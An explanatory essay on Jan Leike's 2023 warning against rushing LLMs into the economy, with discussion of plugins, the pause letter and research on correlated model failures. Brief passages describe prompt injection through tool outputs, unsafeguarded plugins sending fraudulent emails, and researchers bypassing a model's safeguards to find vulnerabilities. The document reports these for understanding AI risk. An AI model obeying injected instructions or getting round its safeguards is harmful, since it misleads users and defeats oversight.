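# Jan Leike's March 2023 warning against rushing language models into the economy

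## The tweet and the weeks around it

In March 2023 Jan Leike posted a short message on Twitter questioning the rush to put large language models to work across the economy. He had led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI since 2021, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him later in 2023 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when they cannot check its work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, then less than four months old, ran on one.

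The tweet was about fifty words long, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied it in full to his weblog. Leike asked people to stop and consider whether it was wise to "deeply integrate LLMs everywhere in the economy" before scrambling to do so. He called LLMs "quite immature technology" and said that "we", which included the people who built them, did not understand how they worked. He warned that without care the result would be "a lot of correlated failures", meaning failures that happen together more often than they would if each had a separate cause.

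Leike objected only to a scramble to integrate LLMs deeply and everywhere in the economy. Deep integration means building an LLM into a product or process so that the work depends on it, as when an insurer sends every claim through the same model. Leike was not describing an office where people occasionally ask ChatGPT to tidy up an email, which loses very little when the answer is bad or the service is down. He also proposed no ban, deadline or regulator. That makes his request easy to agree with but hard to act on, since he did not say who should do the thinking or what they would have to find out before going ahead.

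His reasons also differ in how long they apply. Immaturity is a reason to wait, because products improve. Ignorance of how the models work is a reason to limit what depends on them until that changes, which could take a long time. The worry about correlated failures is about many people relying on the same system at once, so it could remain even after the products mature.

### GPT-4, office software and plugins

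OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model to that point, on 14 March. In the announcement, which Willison (2023) excerpted the same day, the company reported human-level performance on various professional and academic tests but conceded that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. OpenAI had spent six months aligning the model and called the results its best so far, "though far from perfect", on factual accuracy, steerability and staying within the limits set for it.

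OpenAI's safety document for the release was blunter. In its summary, OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle, and concluded that the world needed planning and governance ahead of time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this summary in *AI #4*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. Leike called the technology immature, which was consistent with his employer's published view, but he went further by suggesting that customers might want to hold off.

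When Leike tweeted, some developers already had access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which let them build the model into their own software. In the days around GPT-4's launch, Microsoft and Google both announced that they would put generative AI into their office products for documents, spreadsheets, email, presentations and video calls. Mowshowitz thought this was a big deal that people were neglecting. The announcements also closely matched Leike's phrase "everywhere in the economy".

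A smaller episode from the same days illustrates the risk of depending on one supplier. OpenAI announced, with three days' notice, that it would switch off an older model, code-davinci-002. One researcher, who had been writing a tutorial around it, complained that a year's worth of papers in his field had used the model and would now be hard for others to reproduce. Another observer, Kevin Fischer, argued that building anything on OpenAI's models was risky if the company might withdraw one within a week. OpenAI backed down and let researchers keep their access, as thezvi reported in *AI #5*. The cause was a business decision rather than a malfunction, and the damage was slight, but a whole group of users faced the same problem on the same day.

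Leike's tweet most likely dates from 17 March, three days after the GPT-4 launch. The exact day is a little uncertain because Willison gave the date of his repost, 13 April, but not the date of the original.

On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services such as web search or shopping sites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a developer wrote documentation for a service, and ChatGPT put that documentation and a list of the enabled plugins into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model could then call the service and use what came back. The first twelve partners included Expedia and KAYAK for travel, Instacart for groceries, OpenTable for restaurants, Slack for office messages, and Zapier, which connects other companies' applications to one another. In *March 2023*, his log of that month, Willison (2023) guessed that the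 feature could determine whether a thousand startups succeeded or failed.

If the 17 March date is right, Leike tweeted before OpenAI publicly announced plugins, though he may well have known they were coming. Based on the public record, the office software fits his complaint better. He explained what he had in mind only later.

Other people in the field were saying similar things that week. Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, his newsletter of 21 March, called GPT-4 "more a political moment than a technological one". Clark had worked at OpenAI and had since co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. In a passage that Willison also logged, he argued that neither OpenAI nor its business partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, and that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuses and harms. His argument is close to Leike's second reason, though Leike was talking about how the models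 work inside and Clark about what they can do. The two are connected, because people who didn't understand how GPT-4 worked had to use it to find out what it could do.

### The pause letter

On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the number of signatures that morning. Some people date the letter to 22 March, but Leike's tweet probably came before either date. His request has rather little in common with the letter's, though the two are easy to confuse because the letter became so famous and both used the word "pause".

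The signatories wanted a halt to training that was public and verifiable and covered every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside auditors would enforce. The full text, which Stein-Perlman (2023) reproduced in *FLI open letter*, contains no request to slow the spread of existing models. The signatories looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of those models while society adapted.

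Leike was worried about those models. Even if every laboratory had obeyed the letter, Microsoft and Google could have spent the six months adding existing LLMs to spreadsheet and email software, and his question would have been just as pressing at the end. Businesses could also have adopted LLMs as slowly as Leike might have liked while laboratories trained bigger ones at full speed.

The letter and Leike's warning overlap more in their reasoning than in their remedies. The signatories complained that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, which is close to Leike's second reason. They asked laboratories to concentrate on making current systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, which would have helped with the immaturity he complained of. Two of the dangers they raised, a flood of propaganda and the automation of jobs, come from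 using models rather than training them. But the letter doesn't mention many users failing at once, the most distinctive part of what Leike wrote.

The companies at the centre of the dispute kept fairly quiet. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, noted a day after the release that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had offered little response, while plenty of other people had offered criticism. None of the leading signatories whom Stein-Perlman listed worked at OpenAI, although one of them, Elon Musk, had helped to found it and left in 2018. An early version of the list did include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But the organisers did not verify signatures at first, and according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a number of the people on it turned out not to have signed. Altman's name was almost certainly one of the false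 ones. (In September 2026 Altman did call for AI development to slow down, alongside Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).)

People inside OpenAI disagreed, though the company stayed silent. Within days of the letter, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that people might be surprised by how many at OpenAI had "discussed or even forcefully advocated slowing down". Aaronson was spending the year there working on the theory of AI safety, and he stressed that he spoke only for himself. His remark is the best evidence that Leike was not the only dissenter, but it is weak because he named nobody and did not say whether these colleagues wanted to slow the training of new models, the release of finished ones, or their adoption by everybody else.

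Aaronson declined to sign the letter. Among other things, he asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Some weeks later, he added in *AI safety* that the letter's writers had not consulted the laboratories whose agreement they needed, and that nobody had defined "more powerful than" GPT-4.

In the same essay he divided the supporters of a slowdown into two factions. People worried about superintelligence wanted to stop the training of larger models. He thought people worried about bias and misinformation mainly wanted to prevent wide adoption of tools like GPT. Leike fits neither group, because he was an alignment researcher whose question was about adoption.

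Aaronson's argument against holding back adoption therefore applies to the tweet, although he was not responding to it. He asked how anyone can study the social effects of a technology before society starts using it. The same caution would have delayed the printing press, aviation and the internet. This is a strong argument against a ban on use, but a much weaker one against Leike's request, which left room for gradual and shallow use that would let people study those effects. It does point to a drawback Leike did not mention. Some faults show up only when people rely on a system for real work, so a society that waits to understand LLMs before depending on them may wait longer than it needs to.

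### Who noticed

The clearest public reaction came from Mowshowitz, who contrasted the tweet with the plugin launch as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to safety. The contrast was awkward because OpenAI's own head of alignment had asked people to think before connecting LLMs to everything, and OpenAI was now connecting its LLM to shops, travel agents and office software. Mowshowitz also joked in *AI #5* that the pace was plainly safe and deliberate, since GPT-4 had been out for over a week. The contrast is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives than it seems, because the company's managers could have weighed the same concern and reached a different conclusion, and Mowshowitz himself was unsure how much danger plugins added.

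Others attacked the launch without mentioning Leike. On 24 March the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, posting as davidad (2023), pointed to an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's precautions. The company had cut off internet access for the tool in which ChatGPT ran its own code, so that the code could not affect the outside world. But it had also partnered with Zapier, which let the same model carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 applications. By June Altman was admitting that plugins had not yet found a market, according to Willison's *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*. Willison had not found an outside developer's plugin that he kept using either.

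Willison reposted the tweet on 13 April without comment, giving only Leike's words and title. The pause letter had been public for two weeks by then, so a reader who first saw the tweet there could easily have mistaken it for a late contribution to the debate over the letter.

No newspaper seems to have reported the tweet at the time, and none of Leike's colleagues at OpenAI seems to have answered it publicly. Other news may explain this, since a new model, a plugin launch and an open letter signed by Musk were all competing for coverage that fortnight. Platformer's article on the letter discusses many of the same concerns, including the fear that plugins would create new and unpredictable ways to cause harm, but does not mention Leike. Platformer had asked OpenAI directly about that fear, and the company did not reply.

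## What Leike said he meant

Leike explained the tweet in July 2023 on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he had gone to discuss Superalignment, OpenAI's new project on aligning AI much smarter than people. Rob Wiblin read him the tweet and added that OpenAI had launched plugins within days of it. One listener wanted to know what Leike had meant and whether people inside OpenAI disagreed about how soon to connect GPT-4 to the internet and other services.

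In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, Leike conceded that the tweet was "somewhat ambiguous" and that people had read it in lots of ways. He did not say which readings were wrong. When a listener's question about disagreement came up, he answered neither yes nor no. He said that the people working on plugins sat right next to his team, that the two groups talked, and that OpenAI was "very aware of what can go wrong". That answers a charge of carelessness, which the listener hadn't made, and it doesn't rule out a disagreement about the launch date.

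Leike said he posted the tweet because people were so excited about GPT-4 that they wanted to try it on everything, and he wanted to tell them that it was not quite mature and would fail. He advised them not to connect it to everything yet, to keep a fallback, and to play with the model long enough to understand its limitations. If it wrote code for them, he said, they should either read and understand the code or run it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer and the network.

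### The precautions in one firm

An online retailer might use GPT-4 through the API to answer customers' emails about refunds and to write changes to its billing software.

The retailer could begin by letting the model write replies but not pay refunds. If the model then misstates the returns policy, the customer still gets a bad answer, but no money leaves the account. The firm loses much of the saving it hoped for, because staff still have to approve every refund. OpenAI gave developers similar advice in its June notice *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), recommending that a person confirm before the model sends an email, posts online or buys something. OpenAI was concerned because somebody had demonstrated that text from an outside tool could contain instructions, and that the model might act on them. A dishonest customer could put such instructions in an email to the retailer.

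A fallback, such as a few employees who can take over the inbox, works well when the service goes down because everybody notices, but it works badly when the model is wrong and sounds right, because nobody knows to switch. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still made up facts and stuck to its errors, often more convincingly than earlier models. It also warned that people who came to depend on the model might lose important skills. After a year of automated replies, for example, the retailer may have hardly anyone left who knows the refund rules and can take over the inbox.

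To learn the model's limits, the retailer might run several hundred old emails through it and compare its replies with the ones staff sent. This would expose common mistakes but miss most rare ones. The test would also cover only one version of the model. On 27 June 2023 OpenAI moved every application that used the general name "gpt-4" to a new version, and in July it acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measurements had improved. A developer could avoid the switch by asking for the March version by name. OpenAI had planned to withdraw that version in September, but after hearing from customers it promised to keep it until at least June 2024.

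Leike offered reading code and sandboxing it as alternatives, although they catch different faults. A sandbox contains a program that deletes files or sends customer data to a stranger, but it does not reveal that an otherwise working program charges the wrong sales tax. A careful reader might spot the tax error, but earlier in the same interview Leike told Wiblin that people are "terrible at finding bugs in code" and that he himself could never find all the bugs in a complicated program.

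He went further in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another podcast interview published that month. His team had run preliminary trials in which people who could not program used AI assistance to look for problems in code, and they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". A small retailer with no programmer would be in the same position. Leike reported a more encouraging result from randomised trials on a different task, in which human checkers found 50% more flaws in a summary when a GPT-3.5 model wrote criticisms of it. So the retailer might do better with AI help if someone on the staff understands billing. The retailer should also read the code, sandbox it, and then test the output against bills it knows to be correct.

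### A thousand careful firms

All of this protects the retailer from its own mistakes with the model. Leike's answer did not return to the last sentence of the tweet, which was about many users failing together.

Suppose a thousand retailers have each taken his advice. A change of version like the one in June reaches all those using the general name at once. If the new version handles refunds worse, they all need their fallbacks in the same week, and a temp agency that could cover for one of them may be unable to cover for a thousand. None of them could have discovered this by playing with the model, because the danger depends on how many other firms made the same choice. The advice not to connect everything would partly reduce this danger if most firms followed it, since fewer would depend on the model and a shared fault would do less damage. But holding back would then partly benefit other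 people, and Leike had recommended it only as good sense for the firm.

OpenAI had already described a version of the problem in the GPT-4 system card, where it warned about important decision-makers who act independently but rely on models with correlated outputs. Its example was a group of banks that all consult GPT-4 about risks in the wider economy. They might unintentionally start making similar decisions and create a new danger to the financial system. Leike worked on aligning GPT-4, so he may well have had this passage in mind when he tweeted. That makes it a little odd that his explanation four months later covered only what a single user should do.

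### Did plugins add any risk?

Leike defended plugins by saying they added nothing fundamentally new, because developers could already do the same things through the API. For example, a programmer could write a script that passed GPT-4's output to a travel site or an email account.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had contrasted the tweet with the plugin launch, had made almost the same point in March. He wrote that if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, then the API had already connected it. A commenter bluntly disagreed. An API user could describe a tool in the prompt, the commenter argued, but the description used up some of the limited text the model can take in at once, and a model that misunderstood the tool would keep making the same mistake because it could not learn from its errors. Only OpenAI, not its customers, could train the model to use tools. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI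 had said this. The commenter first admitted to inferring it, then pointed to OpenAI's description of an experimental model that "knows when and how to use plugins".

Mowshowitz revised his post to list four ways in which plugins could add risk. People who couldn't program would be able to use them, and would trust them more readily. Developers would build more of them, because building them had become easier and the rewards were larger. Everyone might fall into bad habits. Finally, OpenAI could train the model to use plugins efficiently, which he said he had missed at first. He still doubted that the underlying change was very large compared with what a determined developer could already do, but he thought the practical effect on users was huge.

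So the two men hardly disagreed about what GPT-4 could do, and by July they had even less to disagree about. In June OpenAI had released API versions of its models trained to recognise when they needed one of a developer's functions and to format the request, so Leike's statement was closer to the truth when he made it than it would have been in March. Plugins were safer than the API in one respect, because OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's web browser to fetching pages, which prevented it from submitting forms. A developer using the API could build a browser without that limit.

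Leike was considering what a model could be made to do, while Mowshowitz was considering how many people would make it do those things and how careful they would be. In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that connecting models to outside tools brought "significant new risks". Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get round safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. Leike could accept all of that, since most of it applies equally to tools that developers connect through the API. But his tweet was about connecting LLMs *everywhere*, and how widely they are connected depends greatly on whether the job takes a programmer a week or a subscriber one click. Mowshowitz therefore has the stronger argument. Later events fit Leike's view better, since plugins had still not found a market by June and their ease of use had not yet spread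 GPT-4 very far.

### Release dates and a general halt

Leike did not want to keep AI out of the economy. He called himself "fundamentally a techno-optimist" and said he was glad the API let so many people try things. He was also trying to automate his own job with AI. When Wiblin asked whether people were already using GPT-4 for anything prematurely, he said "probably" but could not think of a good example. The lack of an example weakens his warning about a scramble, though he might have been reluctant to criticise OpenAI's customers by name.

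Wiblin then suggested that companies now put a model on the internet as soon as they had made it. Leike corrected him, saying that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for eight months before releasing it to the public, and had spent the time testing it and improving its alignment. Eight months is a slight overstatement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that training finished in August 2022, at most seven and a half months before the release. OpenAI had reported only six months of safety work, though it had started testing unfinished versions earlier.

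OpenAI had looked into waiting longer to release GPT-4. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch would affect the race among AI developers, and they expected that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would make the race accelerate less. OpenAI released the model in March anyway. Its staff learned a lot about GPT-4 in the months it did wait, but most customers had no access then and still had to learn the model's limits for themselves.

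Leike had more regrets about ChatGPT. Wiblin asked whether releasing it had raised or lowered the risk of human extinction. Leike found this hard to answer, but thought it "probably would have been better to wait" a little before releasing it. He did not say how long, or what OpenAI should have done with the time. He also thought the public would sooner or later have found out how good LLMs had become, and he was happy that ChatGPT had got people talking about the risks.

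He was much more doubtful about halting AI development altogether. OpenAI could decide to stop training more capable models, he said, but its competitors might carry on. If the five leading laboratories all promised to stop, new start-ups would appear. Chips also keep improving, which makes it cheaper every year to train a model that beats all earlier ones. The chip makers would therefore have to agree too, and so would the companies developing ultraviolet lithography, which prints ever smaller circuits on chips. Leike thought humanity could manage a great deal if things got really scary, but he did not want to rely on that and preferred to work on alignment as if no extra time were coming.

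He did expect that a slowdown might become necessary. He told Wiblin that if models became very powerful while alignment lagged behind, that would be the time to bring the laboratories together and argue that "we should all chill out." On AXRP he explained why even a short delay could be hard to sustain. He imagined a system that was probably safe, a few experts who were still worried, and a company giving up, say, a billion dollars for every week it waited. The experts run more tests, the results are inconclusive, and the pressure to release keeps growing. He proposed getting much better at measuring how aligned a system is, so that there would be less to argue about.

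The argument about the chain from laboratories to chip makers concerns training, and it has little force against waiting to adopt a model. A retailer that keeps GPT-4 out of its billing software avoids GPT-4's billing errors whatever its rivals do. It still faces commercial pressure, because those rivals may cut their prices while it waits. It also faces a coordination problem if the worry is correlated failure, because it gains much less from its caution if its bank, courier and software suppliers have all built the same model into their work. Leike did not draw this parallel, though it would have connected his views on halting AI to the part of the tweet he left unexplained.

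By "pause", Leike most likely meant that people should stop and think before connecting an LLM to something important, and then connect it gradually. This fits his original wording, in which the pause is for thinking. But he gave this explanation months later, as an OpenAI employee whose project had just received a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, so he had some reason to make the tweet sound like friendly advice to customers. His "we" in March included more people than OpenAI's customers. He had asked whether deep integration across the whole economy was wise, and a firm could take all his precautions without helping to answer that question.

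## How correlated failures arise and how large they are

Leike did not explain how the failures he feared would become correlated, either in the tweet or in the interview four months later. Other researchers have worked out the mechanisms, mostly since 2023.

Failures can become correlated in two ways. Many users may depend on one supplier, whose model then goes down, changes or disappears. Or they may use models from different suppliers that make the same mistakes because the suppliers trained them on similar data with similar methods. A retailer can survive an outage by keeping a second supplier's model ready, but that helps much less if both models misread its returns policy in the same way.

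### The arithmetic

Suppose two systems each fail on a given case with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if one system's failure tells you nothing about the other's and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both systems fail by coincidence, and the second is what the correlation adds. With p at 5%, both systems fail in 0.25% of cases (1 in 400) if their failures are uncorrelated, and in 3.1% (about 1 in 32) if r is 0.6.

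Each system still fails 5% of the time, so a firm that tests only its own model will not notice the correlation. The correlation even lowers the chance that at least one of the two fails, from 9.75% to 6.9%. The expected number of failures stays the same, but more of them happen together. That matters when a joint failure does more harm than two separate ones, for instance because one system is supposed to check the other, or because both firms need staff from the same temp agency at once.

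If N systems have an average correlation of r, they are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Ten systems at r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6. An insurer that covered ten similar firms against their models' errors would therefore spread its risk no better than if it covered one or two unrelated firms. Adding more similar firms would hardly help, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

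### When everyone has the same supplier

If a supplier's whole service goes down, r is close to 1 for everyone who relies on it. On 10 June 2025, a routine software update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and users of ChatGPT and the API got errors for hours. Engineers then restored the service to its previous state.

A supplier can also lose the right to offer a working model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June,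 and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. No customer could have predicted the government's action by following Leike's advice to play with the model to learn its limits.

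Buying through different cloud providers didn't help either. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had to restore it there too. Two firms that thought they had different suppliers could have lost the same model on the same evening.

Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed whatever it blocked to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government when it caught people misusing its systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5,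 clearing the model’s return*.

The withdrawal shows that a deployed model can become unavailable to all its users overnight, but it is poor evidence of how much damage that would do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company apologised to its customers for the disruption. But Fable 5 was only three days old, so few firms can have built much around it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most firms could return to what they had used the week before. There seems to be no public estimate of their losses. Losing a model they had relied on for a year would have been much more disruptive.

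The law firm Greenberg Traurig responded by telling companies to review how extensively they had integrated AI models and what they would need to do to keep operating. This is close to what Leike told GPT-4's users in 2023. A second supplier might not be enough, though. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new models from the leading developers. Firms also have trouble judging how likely a repeat is. When *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models in October, the government still had not published its framework or made clear which models the framework covered.

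### Different models, same mistakes

Shared training data can make separately built models fail on the same cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give the example of a small group of qualified people who are missing from the data. Every model trained on those data may reject them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people. If the group makes up one person in a thousand and the data cover 1,000 people, the chance that the group is missing is about 37%. Ten models trained on the same dataset could then all fail the same applicant. If ten developers each collected their own 1,000 records, the chance that all ten missed the group would be about 1 in 22,000. The result is about simple yes-or-no classifiers, but it carries over fairly naturally to LLMs, whose developers all draw heavily on the public internet.

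Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. The average was 60% on Helm, where random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where guessing would give about 13%.

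The 60% is the share of joint errors that were identical, not a correlation, so it cannot go into the formula as r = 0.6. It also doesn't measure how often joint errors happen. It is still useful, because identical errors are the ones that a comparison of two models will miss.

Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when made by different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The researchers also had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. This makes having one LLM check another's work, a precaution a retailer might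 sensibly add to Leike's list, less effective.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured correlation directly. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had been settled between 2019 and 2025. He counted each model's error as the gap between its forecast and the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs came in at 0.75 and 0.74. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro puts it at 1.3.)

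Some of the answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, since many of the events were over before the companies trained the models. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with near certainty. Removing them barely changed the average correlation, which went from 0.77 to 0.78. Leaks therefore probably don't explain the result, although this check would miss a leak that reached only one model or made a model only somewhat more confident.

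A better objection is that even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors on this measure. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss, which is a correlation of 1, yet neither has made a mistake. Some of Spiro's 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty about the future. Uncertainty can't account for all of it, because the models also made many avoidable errors. On the same questions, human forecasters on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

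In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of correlated errors in how companies train models to be helpful. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies could disagree because an LLM chooses its words partly at random. Even so, their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and forty copies did no better than five. Across models from four companies, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes a mixed group of ten equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

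Begin and colleagues then compared versions of the same model from before and after preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers graders preferred. In Tulu 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the intermediate versions, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Because the comparison isolates this one stage, it is good evidence that the stage caused the increase. This suggests that part of the correlation comes from the same training that makes a model useful to customers.

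But a higher correlation doesn't always mean more joint failures. The larger Tulu model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. With both changes included in the formula, the chance that two copies are wrong together falls from about 20% to 18%. For the small model, whose accuracy improved by only two percentage points, it rises from 25% to 29%. So Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar errors is less alarming if accuracy improves fast enough to make joint failures rarer.

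The betting experiment used only two-choice questions from a test built around popular misconceptions. Models trained on human writing are especially likely to share those misconceptions, so the correlation may well be lower on ordinary office work.

### Some questions are hard for everyone

If 90% of refund requests are so simple that no model gets them wrong, and two models each have a 50% chance of getting any of the other 10% wrong, then each model fails on 5% of requests overall. Even if the models were unrelated, they would both fail on 2.5% of requests, ten times the rate that the formula gives for r = 0. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report a correlation of about 0.47 and might blame shared training data.

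Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the earlier measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their criticism carries some weight because Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the best-known theoretical paper on monoculture, the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. The three researchers reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is, then measured how much agreement these estimates didn't explain. On Helm most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. On Hugging Face some remained, and it seemed to track who had built the models rather than which subjects they were good at.

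Jo and colleagues also showed how this correction can hide a real monoculture. The method has no independent measure of question difficulty, so it estimates difficulty from which questions the models get wrong. When the researchers ran it on OpenAI's models alone, any question those models all got wrong counted as hard. They therefore found almost no correlation, although the models presumably have a lot in common. The correlation among OpenAI's models came back as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. They could not tell whether the Helm models are independent or so alike that the test fails.

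The correlations in these studies don't measure shared flaws alone, and 0.77 doesn't necessarily apply to LLMs in general. A firm that only wants to know how often two models will fail together doesn't need to know why they do. In the refund example, both fail on 2.5% of requests whatever the reason. But the reason matters for choosing a remedy. The firm can look for a model with a different background if its models share a quirk of training, but it needs a better model or a person if the requests are hard for any model.

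### From shared mistakes to economic damage

None of these experiments measured a loss to anyone. The classic argument that losses should follow comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), in which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan considered firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm on its own makes better choices with an accurate algorithm than with its own less accurate judgement. But if they all use the algorithm, they all pass over the same good candidates that it underrates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms can end up with worse hires overall than if each had relied on its own judgement. This can happen even if the algorithm never malfunctions, and no single firm has a reason to stop using it.

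Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated job market, using real résumés and job descriptions that 20 LLMs had scored. In one version, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used the scores of an LLM picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so they weren't necessarily all rejected unfairly.

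The results were more mixed when each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired worst when they all used the same LLM, as the theory predicts. They hired best when they used the newest model from each of several companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found jobs did best when every firm used the same LLM, because the favoured ones got several offers and could choose. A monoculture in hiring would therefore hurt some people and help others, and the net effect isn't obviously negative.

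Spiro tested whether real people's forecasts had drifted towards LLM predictions, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They had, slightly, but the drift disappeared once he accounted for forecasters generally moving towards the truth as news came in. This is weak evidence of safety, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and because Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who have little reason to defer to a less accurate machine. An overworked claims clerk might defer much more.

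The size of any damage also depends on how many firms use AI and how much they rely on it. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The figure covers older kinds of AI as well as LLMs, and it counts a firm that occasionally drafts emails with ChatGPT the same as one that couldn't process an order without it. It also doesn't show how many firms share a supplier.

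Financial regulators take the danger seriously but don't claim that it has already caused a crisis. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, warned about both routes to correlated failure: banks' dependence on a small number of AI suppliers, and the possibility that widespread use of the same models and data would make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. The second warning resembles the one about banks in OpenAI's own GPT-4 safety document. The board also asked authorities to fill the gaps in their data on how financial firms use AI. They would need that data to tell how many banks a single faulty model would reach.

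## Leike's later views, and whether models are now mature and understood

Leike's tweet was about technology that companies were already selling, but most of his public statements since mid-2023 have been about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The plan, which Leike discussed on AXRP, was to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. He told Wiblin that this was "pretty likely going to work", partly because judging work is often easier than producing it. Even on schedule, the project would have done little before 2027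 for a retailer using GPT-4 in its billing software.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a thread on X, formerly Twitter. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team that same week, less than a year into its planned four years.

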